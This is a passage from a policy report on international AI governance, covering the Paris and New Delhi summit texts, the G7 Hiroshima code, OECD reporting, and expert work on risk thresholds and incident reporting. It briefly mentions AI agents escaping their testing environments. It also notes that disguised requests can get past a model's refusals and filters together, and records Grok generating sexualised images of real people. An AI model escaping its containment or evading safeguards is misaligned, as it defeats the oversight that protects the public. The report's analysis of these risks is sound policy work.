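The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text did not give enough "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions about AI and national security. Five months later, a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text.

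The US government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The best evidence of them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he warned against excessive regulation. In the transcript printed by The Spectator, he added that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Vance had already left, according to DW, when Macron replied in his closing speech that he too wanted less red tape, but that trustworthy AI required some regulation.

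RUSI also mentions widespread speculation that the wording on diversity and inclusion put the Americans off. The statement refers to gender equality, linguistic diversity and reducing inequalities, and its signatories committed to a new UN dialogue on AI governance. Any of these could have led the new administration to refuse to sign.

Britain's stated objection was therefore nearly the opposite of America's apparent one. A stronger passage on frontier risk might have satisfied Britain, but it would probably not have persuaded America to sign.

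### The New Delhi Declaration

India organised its summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars. The declaration has a short passage on each pillar, and in most of them the signatories "take note" of a voluntary initiative. These initiatives include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy, and a set of principles on retraining workers. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier".

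The nearest equivalent is a passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories agreed that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that might be useful to governments that want to test models. The declaration contains no request for governments or companies to run tests or act on bad results.

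The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to member states on 10 February, contains the same passage on security word for word, so this wording was not a last-minute compromise. European governments had more than a week to ask for something stronger, but whether any did is not public. The draft was itself a revision, so an earlier version may have gone further.

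Eighty-six countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 89 countries and two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). The embassy's list seems to date from between those two counts, because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

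The United States, Britain and China all signed the New Delhi declaration, the first summit text all three have signed since Bletchley. Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba signed it too. Governments this hostile to one another could sign the same text because it requires almost nothing of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments.

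Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with its reasons for not signing in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains even less on global governance and does not mention national security. The government may have decided that staying outside achieved nothing, or it may not have wanted to snub India. Britain also made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which fits the explanation, which Downing Street had rejected, that it was following the American position.

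The American signature is easier to understand because the new text drops the references to gender equality, human rights and the UN, and refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty" and industry-led measures. Signing also did not signal any new closeness to Beijing. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India used the summit to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI.

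### What the companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February a group of AI companies and other developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had made the Seoul commitments, and four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It names no Chinese company.

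The companies made two voluntary promises. The first was to produce anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The second was to help develop datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in languages and cultures that are underrepresented in existing tests. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that the companies kept "flexibility" over their tools and evaluation methods.

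The stated aim of these commitments is to make AI work well for more people, so Fortune's label, "safety commitments", is generous. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could improve safety, because safeguards that developers have tested mostly in English may fail in other languages. But the commitments include nothing comparable to the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, and no follow-up on how well the companies had kept that promise.

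### Severe risk and the right to set rules

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summit series as moving from existential risk at Bletchley to the "real-world impact" of AI in New Delhi. People who had worked on Bletchley mostly saw this as a loss. RUSI writes that the AI safety community expected priorities to shift in Paris, but also expected governments to respect what Bletchley had started. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Paris a missed opportunity. Other forums already dealt with AI's effects on jobs, energy and development, but none was dedicated to the most capable models. Governments therefore lost their only regular meeting on that subject when the summits changed focus.

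Supporters of a wider summit argue that countries with no AI industry deserve to be heard on global rules and on how much risk is acceptable, because an engineered pathogen would harm them too. Many of these countries also have more immediate problems, such as the cost of computing power or models that work badly in local languages. A meeting that discusses only catastrophe gives their governments little reason to attend. Critics could also complain that a small club of rich countries is deciding for everyone else.

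That complaint is only partly fair to Bletchley. The 28 countries that signed there had more than half of the world's population and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. But only three were African, compared with seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. The later lists also have gaps. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, signed in Paris but not in New Delhi, and the 89 countries that signed in New Delhi are still fewer than half of the UN's members.

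How much standing a group of governments needs depends on whom its rules would cover. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, so if they and a few other governments agreed on a threshold for their own companies, it would cover nearly every frontier model. They would not need anyone else's permission to do this, but they would need much wider consent to tell other countries what they may build or buy.

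It is also unclear whether the newcomers pushed severe risk off the agenda. The host sets the agenda, and France had chosen its broad list of topics before the summit met. The United States, a founding member of the series, made the most prominent attack on AI safety in Paris. No public record shows developing countries asking to remove language on catastrophic risk, although most of the negotiation took place in private. A summit of the original 28 countries, with the same French host and American vice president, would probably have produced a similar text.

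### The Oxford proposals

Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned that the series could lose its focus and proposed a way of running it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo. Its 30 authors included researchers in Britain, China and North America and staff of Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation.

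The memo mainly proposed splitting each summit in two. A core group of governments, with the leading AI companies as members or observers, would negotiate on advanced AI. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. The memo suggested 16 possible members for the core group, including the United States, China, India, the EU and the United Arab Emirates. None was from Africa or Latin America, so the core group would probably still have drawn the complaint that it was a small club.

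If this system had existed at the time of the Seoul summit, the threshold promise might have turned out differently. The core group would have put it on a multi-year roadmap. Officials and technical experts could have met between summits to review a first draft, and a small permanent staff would have recorded who had contributed. France would then have taken over the unfinished work when it became the summit's host.

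| Question | The 2025 proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A core track on advanced AI and a broad track on public benefit | Broad summits with working groups by theme |
| Agenda | A roadmap shared by the past, present and next hosts | Each host sets its own |
| Staff | A small team kept on from summit to summit, plus the host's officials | No lasting team |
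| Choice of host | Core members bid and vote two years ahead, with rotation between regions | Hosts announced up to 2028, but no formal bidding system |
| Frequency | Every year, with smaller meetings in between | Twelve months from Paris to New Delhi, then sixteen to Geneva |

In July 2026 an overlapping group of researchers, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), reviewed the series in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They welcomed the growth in participation and the early announcement of hosts, but found that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

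There is a strong case for a permanent staff, which would cost little and would at least have had to report that the Seoul deadline had passed. The 2025 memo recommended a small team rather than a full secretariat, partly because it was unclear where to put a secretariat. The OECD, for example, has the staff and the experience, but China is not a member.

Coordination between hosts looks less promising, since two hosts can coordinate on an agenda that omits frontier risk. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one, which is close to what the memo recommended, but frontier risk still became less prominent.

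A separate track would give governments time to discuss severe risk apart from jobs and energy, but it could not make them want an agreement. Any useful core group would include the United States, whose vice president had just told the summit that he was not there to discuss safety, and China, which had not signed in Seoul. Velasco and colleagues recognised this in 2025, calling sustained political will the main challenge and more important than any particular design.

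### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It was not among the 16 countries that the Oxford memo suggested for the core group, so it could not have bid under the memo's rules. But the memo also favoured neutral venues, because both the United States and China need to feel able to attend.

The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities, using AI for prosperity and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme and seek support for possible initiatives. The Swiss government has set aside nearly 6 million francs for the organisation, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du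 Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It also plans preparatory events and consultations, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. These might serve some of the purposes the Oxford group had in mind for interim meetings, but the published plans do not include checking on earlier promises.

According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted to bring in developing countries and make AI governance work in practice. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), which summarises a consultation held that spring, found support for concrete tools that would remain useful after the summit.

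Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, is among the Swiss politicians who want more from the Geneva summit. He argued on 25 November that it must not end with just a group photo. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) calls for an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and dangerous pathogens, and for independent testing, since developers still largely check their own models. One of his precedents is Basel, where regulators have negotiated rules for the world's banks for about fifty years. Each country puts the Basel standards into effect by writing them into its own rules, without a treaty, and an AI threshold could work the same way.

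Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion calling for an ambitious summit and funding for it. Andrey reports that the government now supports the motion. The official priorities are broad enough to include thresholds and testing, but the government has not announced a proposal on either.

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both made the Seoul commitments, are based there.

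## The G7 code of conduct and its reporting system

The G7 finished its own texts on advanced AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Its leaders had launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit in that city in May 2023 to agree on rules for generative AI. On 30 October they welcomed a set of guiding principles for developers and a code of conduct that covers the same eleven points in more detail. The G7 (2023) promised to review and update both. That December, ministers endorsed a wider package that included the two documents. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call this a promising sign of international alignment.

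### Eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations working on "the most advanced AI systems". It does not define these systems by a compute or capability threshold. Its eleven actions fall into six groups.

| Subject | What developers should do | Words that leave room for discretion |
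|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (action 1) | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, using both internal and independent external tests | "appropriate measures"; "unreasonable risks" |
| Incidents and misuse (2 and 4) | Watch for problems after release, and share information about them with other developers, governments and researchers | "where appropriate"; "work towards" |
| Disclosure (3 and 5) | Publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, and how the developer manages risk | "meaningful information"; "sufficient transparency" |
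| Security (6) | Protect models and data from intruders and from disloyal staff | "robust" |
| Technical standards and labelling (7 and 10) | Help write international standards and adopt them; help users recognise AI-generated content | "where appropriate"; "where technically feasible" |
| Research and data (8, 9 and 11) | Study safety, work on problems such as climate change and disease, and protect personal data and intellectual property | "prioritize"; "appropriate" |

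The first action is the most relevant to severe risk. Developers should test whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether they have offensive cyber capabilities, and whether they can copy themselves or train other models. But developers need only pay attention to these dangers "as appropriate". The ministers in Seoul chose some of the same examples almost seven months later.

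If a trial shows that a new model raises novices' success on weapons-related tasks from 10% to 25%, then under the code the developer should add safeguards until the risk is no longer "unreasonable". The developer decides when that is, and the code does not set a test result at which it must withhold the model. The Seoul commitments are stricter on this point because they at least require a company to name its threshold.

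One sentence in the code's introduction resembles a red line. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that facilitate terrorism, enable criminal misuse or pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. Read literally, this would rule out most chatbots, since a fraudster can use nearly any of them to write a convincing email. Developers therefore have to assume that some misuse is tolerable, but the code does not indicate how much.

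This looseness made the code easier to agree on. In October 2023 the EU was close to finishing a binding AI law, while Japan preferred voluntary guidelines and the United States relied largely on promises from companies. All three could accept a list of actions that each was free to apply in its own way.

### How the reporting system works

The code did not include a way to check whether anyone followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop one, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that year and opened the reporting system on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

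An organisation takes part by filling in a questionnaire. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's seven subjects: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website and encourages organisations to update them every year.

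At first the OECD invited AI developers to take part from every jurisdiction that adheres to its AI Principles. China does not adhere to them, so that rule excluded DeepSeek and Alibaba. Version 2.0, which opened in 2026, also accepts organisations that supply or use advanced AI without developing it. According to IT-Online, the OECD's deputy secretary-general said the new version's simpler format would particularly help small and medium-sized businesses.

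Nobody checks whether participants' answers are true. The OECD lists participants on its website under a Hiroshima Process "brand" but, as CADE notes, does not endorse or certify them. If a company says that independent experts test its models before release, the OECD does not ask for the experts' names or findings. The system has no penalty for a false answer, though a company that publishes one might face action under national laws against misleading customers or investors.

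Organizations also don't have to update their filings. A company could have described a policy of pausing dangerous work in April 2025, dropped it in May and left the old answer online.

### Who has filed

Thirteen companies had promised to file when the system opened. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and Mistral were not on the list, although all three had made the Seoul commitments and came from countries whose companies were eligible.

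The first filings appeared in April 2025. They came from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the total for the first round at 25. On 2 October 2026, the public record for version 2.0 listed 31 organisations, seven of them Japanese companies, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

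The report compares the second round's 31 participants with the original 19, an increase of 63%. The first round's final total was 25, and the increase from that figure is 24%. The second round was also open to many more kinds of organisation, so the number of frontier developers taking part may not have grown at all.

The number of participants is also a poor measure of how much of the industry the system covers. A handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, so governments would learn more about severe risk from one filing by Meta or xAI than from ten by businesses that use someone else's chatbot. Organisations that only use AI can still report useful information about how it behaves in a bank or a hospital, but they usually cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

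The OECD's 2025 analysis of the first round covered 20 filings and described the filers' practices without scoring them. It found, for example, that watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated content were still at an early stage and mostly confined to large technology companies. The OECD has since begun a series on the second round, starting with *Inside AI risk management*. The second instalment, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how organisations control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

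### Whether the answers are comparable

The OECD hopes that a common questionnaire will let readers compare companies. Comparing them on severe risk is harder than it sounds, as the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate. Both companies promised to file in the first round. If asked in late 2025 how they identified severe biological risk, both could have truthfully given the same answer, that they tested each model against a written capability threshold.

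Both thresholds concerned much the same people, since OpenAI's framework defined novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. But the companies could still have measured a model's help to these people differently, because OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021, whereas Anthropic's definition gave no baseline.

Suppose both companies test the same model, and Anthropic uses today's tools, including rival chatbots, as its baseline. The model could then show a large gain in OpenAI's trial and a small one in Anthropic's. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the model gives meaningful help, and Anthropic that it does not help significantly. Their descriptions of the testing might still be almost identical, so a reader who saw nothing else would not know that the companies had reached opposite conclusions.

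To compare the companies' trials, a reader would need to know who took part in each one, what they attempted, which tools the control group had, the results and what the company did next. The questionnaire mostly asks organisations to describe their practices, and a practice can look sound in a description even when its results are alarming. More exact questions would help, but some of the answers could be useful to an attacker. A company could give those answers to a government in confidence, but the OECD's system doesn't allow for this because it publishes submissions in full.

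G7 ministers recognised part of the problem in their declaration of 29 May 2026 (G7, 2026). They praised the revised questionnaire and promised to discuss the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", including with the OECD and the international network of government bodies that test AI.

### Whether publicity changes conduct

The case for the system is that a company behaves better when it has to describe its behaviour in public. To answer a question about incident reports, for example, someone at the company has to find out who handles them, and may discover that nobody does. Participants reported several internal benefits from filing, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Salesforce, which helped to develop the questionnaire, believes that reporting can also win it business and make the many different sets of AI rules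 easier to manage, according to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

Both pieces of evidence come from organisations that chose to take part, and Salesforce has an interest in the system's success. Companies that expect to look good are more likely to file, so impressive filings may show only that careful companies volunteer. The frontier developers on the launch list were already publishing much about their safety work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have safety frameworks, which they promised in Seoul, not at the OECD.

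Public reporting has worked elsewhere under stricter rules. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the reported totals fell by nearly half in about a decade. Some of the drop came from changes in how factories counted. But because reporting was compulsory and the figures were in pounds of each chemical, newspapers and local campaigners could also rank the worst polluters and put pressure on them. The OECD's system is voluntary, and its answers are mostly prose.

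The objection that companies grade themselves is therefore largely right, although most only describe what they do and leave readers to judge it. SaferAI's scores for the companies' safety frameworks show that outsiders can learn something from self-reported text. An outside group could score the OECD filings in the same way, but it would still be relying on what the companies wrote.

A better test would follow the same organisations over several years. If filers adopted new practices soon after answering questions about them, and did so sooner than similar companies that did not file, that would be evidence that reporting changes conduct. Nobody can run that test properly yet, because there were 25 filings in one round and 31 in the next, under a revised questionnaire. For now, the system probably helps willing companies organise their procedures, but there is little reason to think it restrains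 reluctant ones.

Answers to the questionnaire could also matter more once other rules refer to them. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the questionnaire as a complement to the EU's binding rules, so a company may be able to use some of its work for both.

### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the spirit of the process. 春夏冬 reports that the group grew from 54 countries and the EU in 2024 to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026. A separate Partners' Community of companies and other organisations, which supports the group's work, had 52 members in October 2026.

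A government can join the Friends Group without writing the code into law or persuading its companies to file. This makes joining easy, and the group has more than twice as many member countries as version 2.0 has filings. Most of these countries have no frontier developer that could report. Membership may matter more to them as buyers, because a ministry choosing an AI system can ask the supplier whether it has filed a report and, if so, read it.

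The G7 says it wants more developing countries to join. A larger group would make the code more credible as an international standard, but it would not bring in the leading Chinese developers.

### The Evian summit

France held the G7 presidency in 2026. At their May meeting, the G7 digital ministers acknowledged that people might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and called for "a pro-innovation approach" to these risks. The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June.

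By then the Europeans and others had a more urgent worry. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the US ordered the suspension of Anthropic's models on 12 June, and that the company shut down two of them worldwide without advance notice. Companies in allied countries lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

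On the last day, the leaders met about a dozen technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the Europeans wanted checks on American dominance. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes talks about a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give approved allies access to leading American models. For much of the summit, the leaders were therefore concerned with who could use frontier models rather than how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must stop.

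The leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, but none was about frontier AI. The main passage on it is a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is mostly about the world economy. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, which consists of financial officials, to share more information "as appropriate" given recent developments in frontier models. They did not adopt a threshold or a common evaluation for frontier models, or set a date for adopting either.

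Bitter's assessment of the summit is more favourable. It reports that leaders unanimously agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. But the phrase comes from the leaders' call on protecting children online, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, where the standards are meant "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders were not referring to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

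Emmanuel Macron described a more ambitious plan at his closing press conference. He said the leaders had agreed to work on "a platform for cooperation to jointly establish common standards" among democracies, and that ministers would finalise it in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He wanted better regulation of frontier models, partly to keep them away from authoritarian regimes. Such a platform would presumably exclude China, so it could not produce a standard covering both leading AI powers.

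In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about an organisation to deal with AI safety, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers then met online on 20 October, and the host issued a chair's statement summarising the discussion. Such a statement commits the other governments to less than a joint declaration would.

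That statement goes further than the May declaration by including unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control among the risks. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. For the practical work, they looked to existing arrangements, including the OECD, the network of government testers and the Hiroshima reporting system, rather than creating a new organisation.

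They did consider a dedicated high-level group for coordination, including when a serious development in frontier AI affects several fields at once, but the chair's statement lists it only as an option. Four G7 groups currently share responsibility, bringing together digital officials, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and diplomats. If a new model began finding flaws in banking software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in operating systems and browsers, all four might have reason to act, but none would clearly be in charge.

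## The OECD's work on thresholds and incident reports

Two months after ministers in Seoul promised to develop proposals for thresholds, the OECD began asking experts and the public what good thresholds would look like. It was also designing a standard form for reporting harm from AI. The two projects are connected because setting a limit on risk requires knowing how often and how badly AI systems fail.

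### The survey and the consultation

The public consultation ran on the OECD's website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It had six open questions, including how far compute thresholds are appropriate, what other kinds of threshold might help and what requirements should apply to a system that crosses one. Forty-five people and organisations replied.

The expert survey ran from mid-September to mid-October. The organisers invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's own network of AI experts. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. About two-thirds of the experts lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, and about a fifth worked in the private sector. They rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The questions included who should set thresholds, how to justify them and who should check whether a system has crossed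 one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both exercises.

The experts agreed most about procedure. The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (+1.56), followed by a warning that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54). The least popular was that AI companies alone should set them (-1.43), which is close to what the Seoul commitments allow. The experts also disliked the idea of governments alone setting thresholds (-0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (+1.08).

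On the thresholds themselves, the average scores were as follows.

| Type | Should some thresholds be of this type? | Best-supported use | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +0.28 | Choosing which models to examine further (+0.68) | Compute alone cannot show that a risk is unacceptable (+1.20) |
| Capability | +1.13 | Showing when a model needs more safeguards (+1.21) | Existing tests of models are limited (+1.21) |
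| Risk | +1.07 | Informing decisions about release (+1.22) | Companies may play down the risk (+1.44) |
| Red line | +1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system (+1.07) | No statement on this |

The survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds, a narrower definition than most campaigners and diplomats use.

Compute thresholds divided the experts more than anything else in the survey. The standard deviation of the answers was 0.97, about what an even split between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would produce. Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute even as a first filter (-0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (+0.79). The size of that gap is uncertain because only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector. In the consultation, 26 participants wanted compute thresholds used alongside other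 kinds, three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

The experts were less supportive of capability thresholds when these could halt development. They gave an average of only +0.50 to using thresholds to decide whether development should pause, and this was the second most divisive statement. Support was higher, at +0.83, when the statement specified that the company lacked adequate safeguards, roughly the situation covered by clause IV of the Seoul commitments.

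The experts also wanted a limit above which risk is unacceptable (+1.25), but they did not agree on how strictly to apply it. One statement was that exceeding the limit should not automatically bar a system from release, because risk estimates are too unreliable. Its average score was zero. The experts also had no clear favourite among the ways of choosing the limit, with expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scoring about +0.6.

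Schuett had earlier co-written, with Koessler and Anderljung, the paper that suggested deriving capability thresholds from an agreed level of risk. Consultation participants recommended that paper more often than any other source, but survey respondents gave its central idea only modest support (+0.54), and those from the private sector were almost neutral (-0.08). This is some evidence that the experts did not simply endorse the organisers' views.

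The survey is useful evidence on how to design a threshold, but none of its 98 statements proposed an actual value that ministers could have used. For example, an expert could agree that capability thresholds should draw on trials with human volunteers without saying whether a gain of 5 or 25 percentage points would be too much. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have implied that thresholds are suitable, though some participants raised doubts anyway.

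### What nuclear power and aviation can teach

In February 2025 the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, held a session on thresholds at the Paris summit. Specialists from the nuclear and aviation industries met people from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office, among others. Choi and Rogers (2025) described the discussion in a post on the OECD's blog.

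The participants discussed American aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures. Regulators originally derived it from accident records. Aircraft were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

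(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Engineers check such a figure by measuring how often an aircraft's parts fail and combining the results. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. A manufacturer cannot check the figure through test flights alone, because it would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours.

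The same calculation would be misleading for a chatbot. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and adds one filter for questions and another for answers. If each defence misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, multiplying the figures gives a one-in-a-billion chance that a harmful request gets past all three. But a request disguised well enough to get past one defence may get past the others too, so their failures are not independent. Attackers can also keep trying until they find a disguise that works, and then share it.

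AI developers also lack the accident records that aviation regulators started with. Participants in Paris noted that frontier systems are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents. A year of safe use is some evidence about that year's model, but much weaker evidence about its successor. No one can estimate how many ways a general-purpose model might fail, as was done for aircraft with the assumed figure of 100.

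Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. That is a fair argument against waiting for a long accident record before setting a limit. Early nuclear analysts, though, could borrow failure data for pumps, valves and switches from other industries, and AI has no obvious equivalent for the behaviour of a new model. The nuclear example therefore supports setting a provisional limit early and revising it, but it doesn't show that AI developers could already calculate whether they meet a limit as strict as aviation's.

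The participants noted that developers' thresholds mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. They warned against requiring the same standard of evidence for all of them, because cybercrime is well established and the risks from autonomous AI are newer. They added that any threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that expressing it as a precise probability can hide that judgement. The session ended without a proposed threshold.

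Data was still scarce in late 2026. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December, argues that governments often cannot confidently estimate the probability or severity of emerging AI risks. The post, which does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views, presents a guide that suggests relying less on such predictions and more on making society resilient, for instance by limiting how far harm can spread. That advice is sensible with or without thresholds, but a government would still have to decide whether to allow the release of a particular model.

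### Incidents and hazards

Better records of past failures would help with part of this problem. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for collecting them, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including a database of product recalls, and reduced them to 29.

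The format distinguishes incidents from hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

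An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. If a self-driving car misreads a signal, the event is a hazard if the car stops just in time and an incident if it hits someone.

Much of what worries governments about frontier AI falls into the second category, hazards. The December blog post mentions recent cases of AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their testing environments. An escape that harms nobody would be a hazard, as would a model's discovery of thousands of software flaws that no attacker has yet used. But the definition sets no probability for "plausibly", so it could cover the release of any highly capable model or, if read more strictly, might cover only near misses.

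The form has five levels of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The levels come from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which reserves "serious incident" for deaths and similarly grave harm.

### One incident on the form

In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly in reply, and the victims included children. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, made "urgent contact" with X, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Indonesia blocked access to Grok.

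The table uses details from the OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* to show how someone could have reported the case. Asterisks mark the seven mandatory fields.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | Grok creates sexualised images of real people without their consent |
| Description* | Users asked Grok to alter photographs, and it posted the results in public threads |
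| How the AI system is related to the incident* | Intentional misuse; perhaps also direct cause |
| Who is submitting the report* | For example, a victim or a regulator, with role and affiliation |
| Supporting material* | News reports and official statements |
| Severity* | Incident or serious incident |
| Type of harm* | Psychological; reputational; human or fundamental rights |
| Date first known | Early January 2026 at the latest |
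| Countries | Several, including Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and the United States |
| AI system, and its developer or operator (two fields) | Grok; xAI |
| Quantity of harm | Millions of images |
| People affected | Children; general public; women, under "other" |
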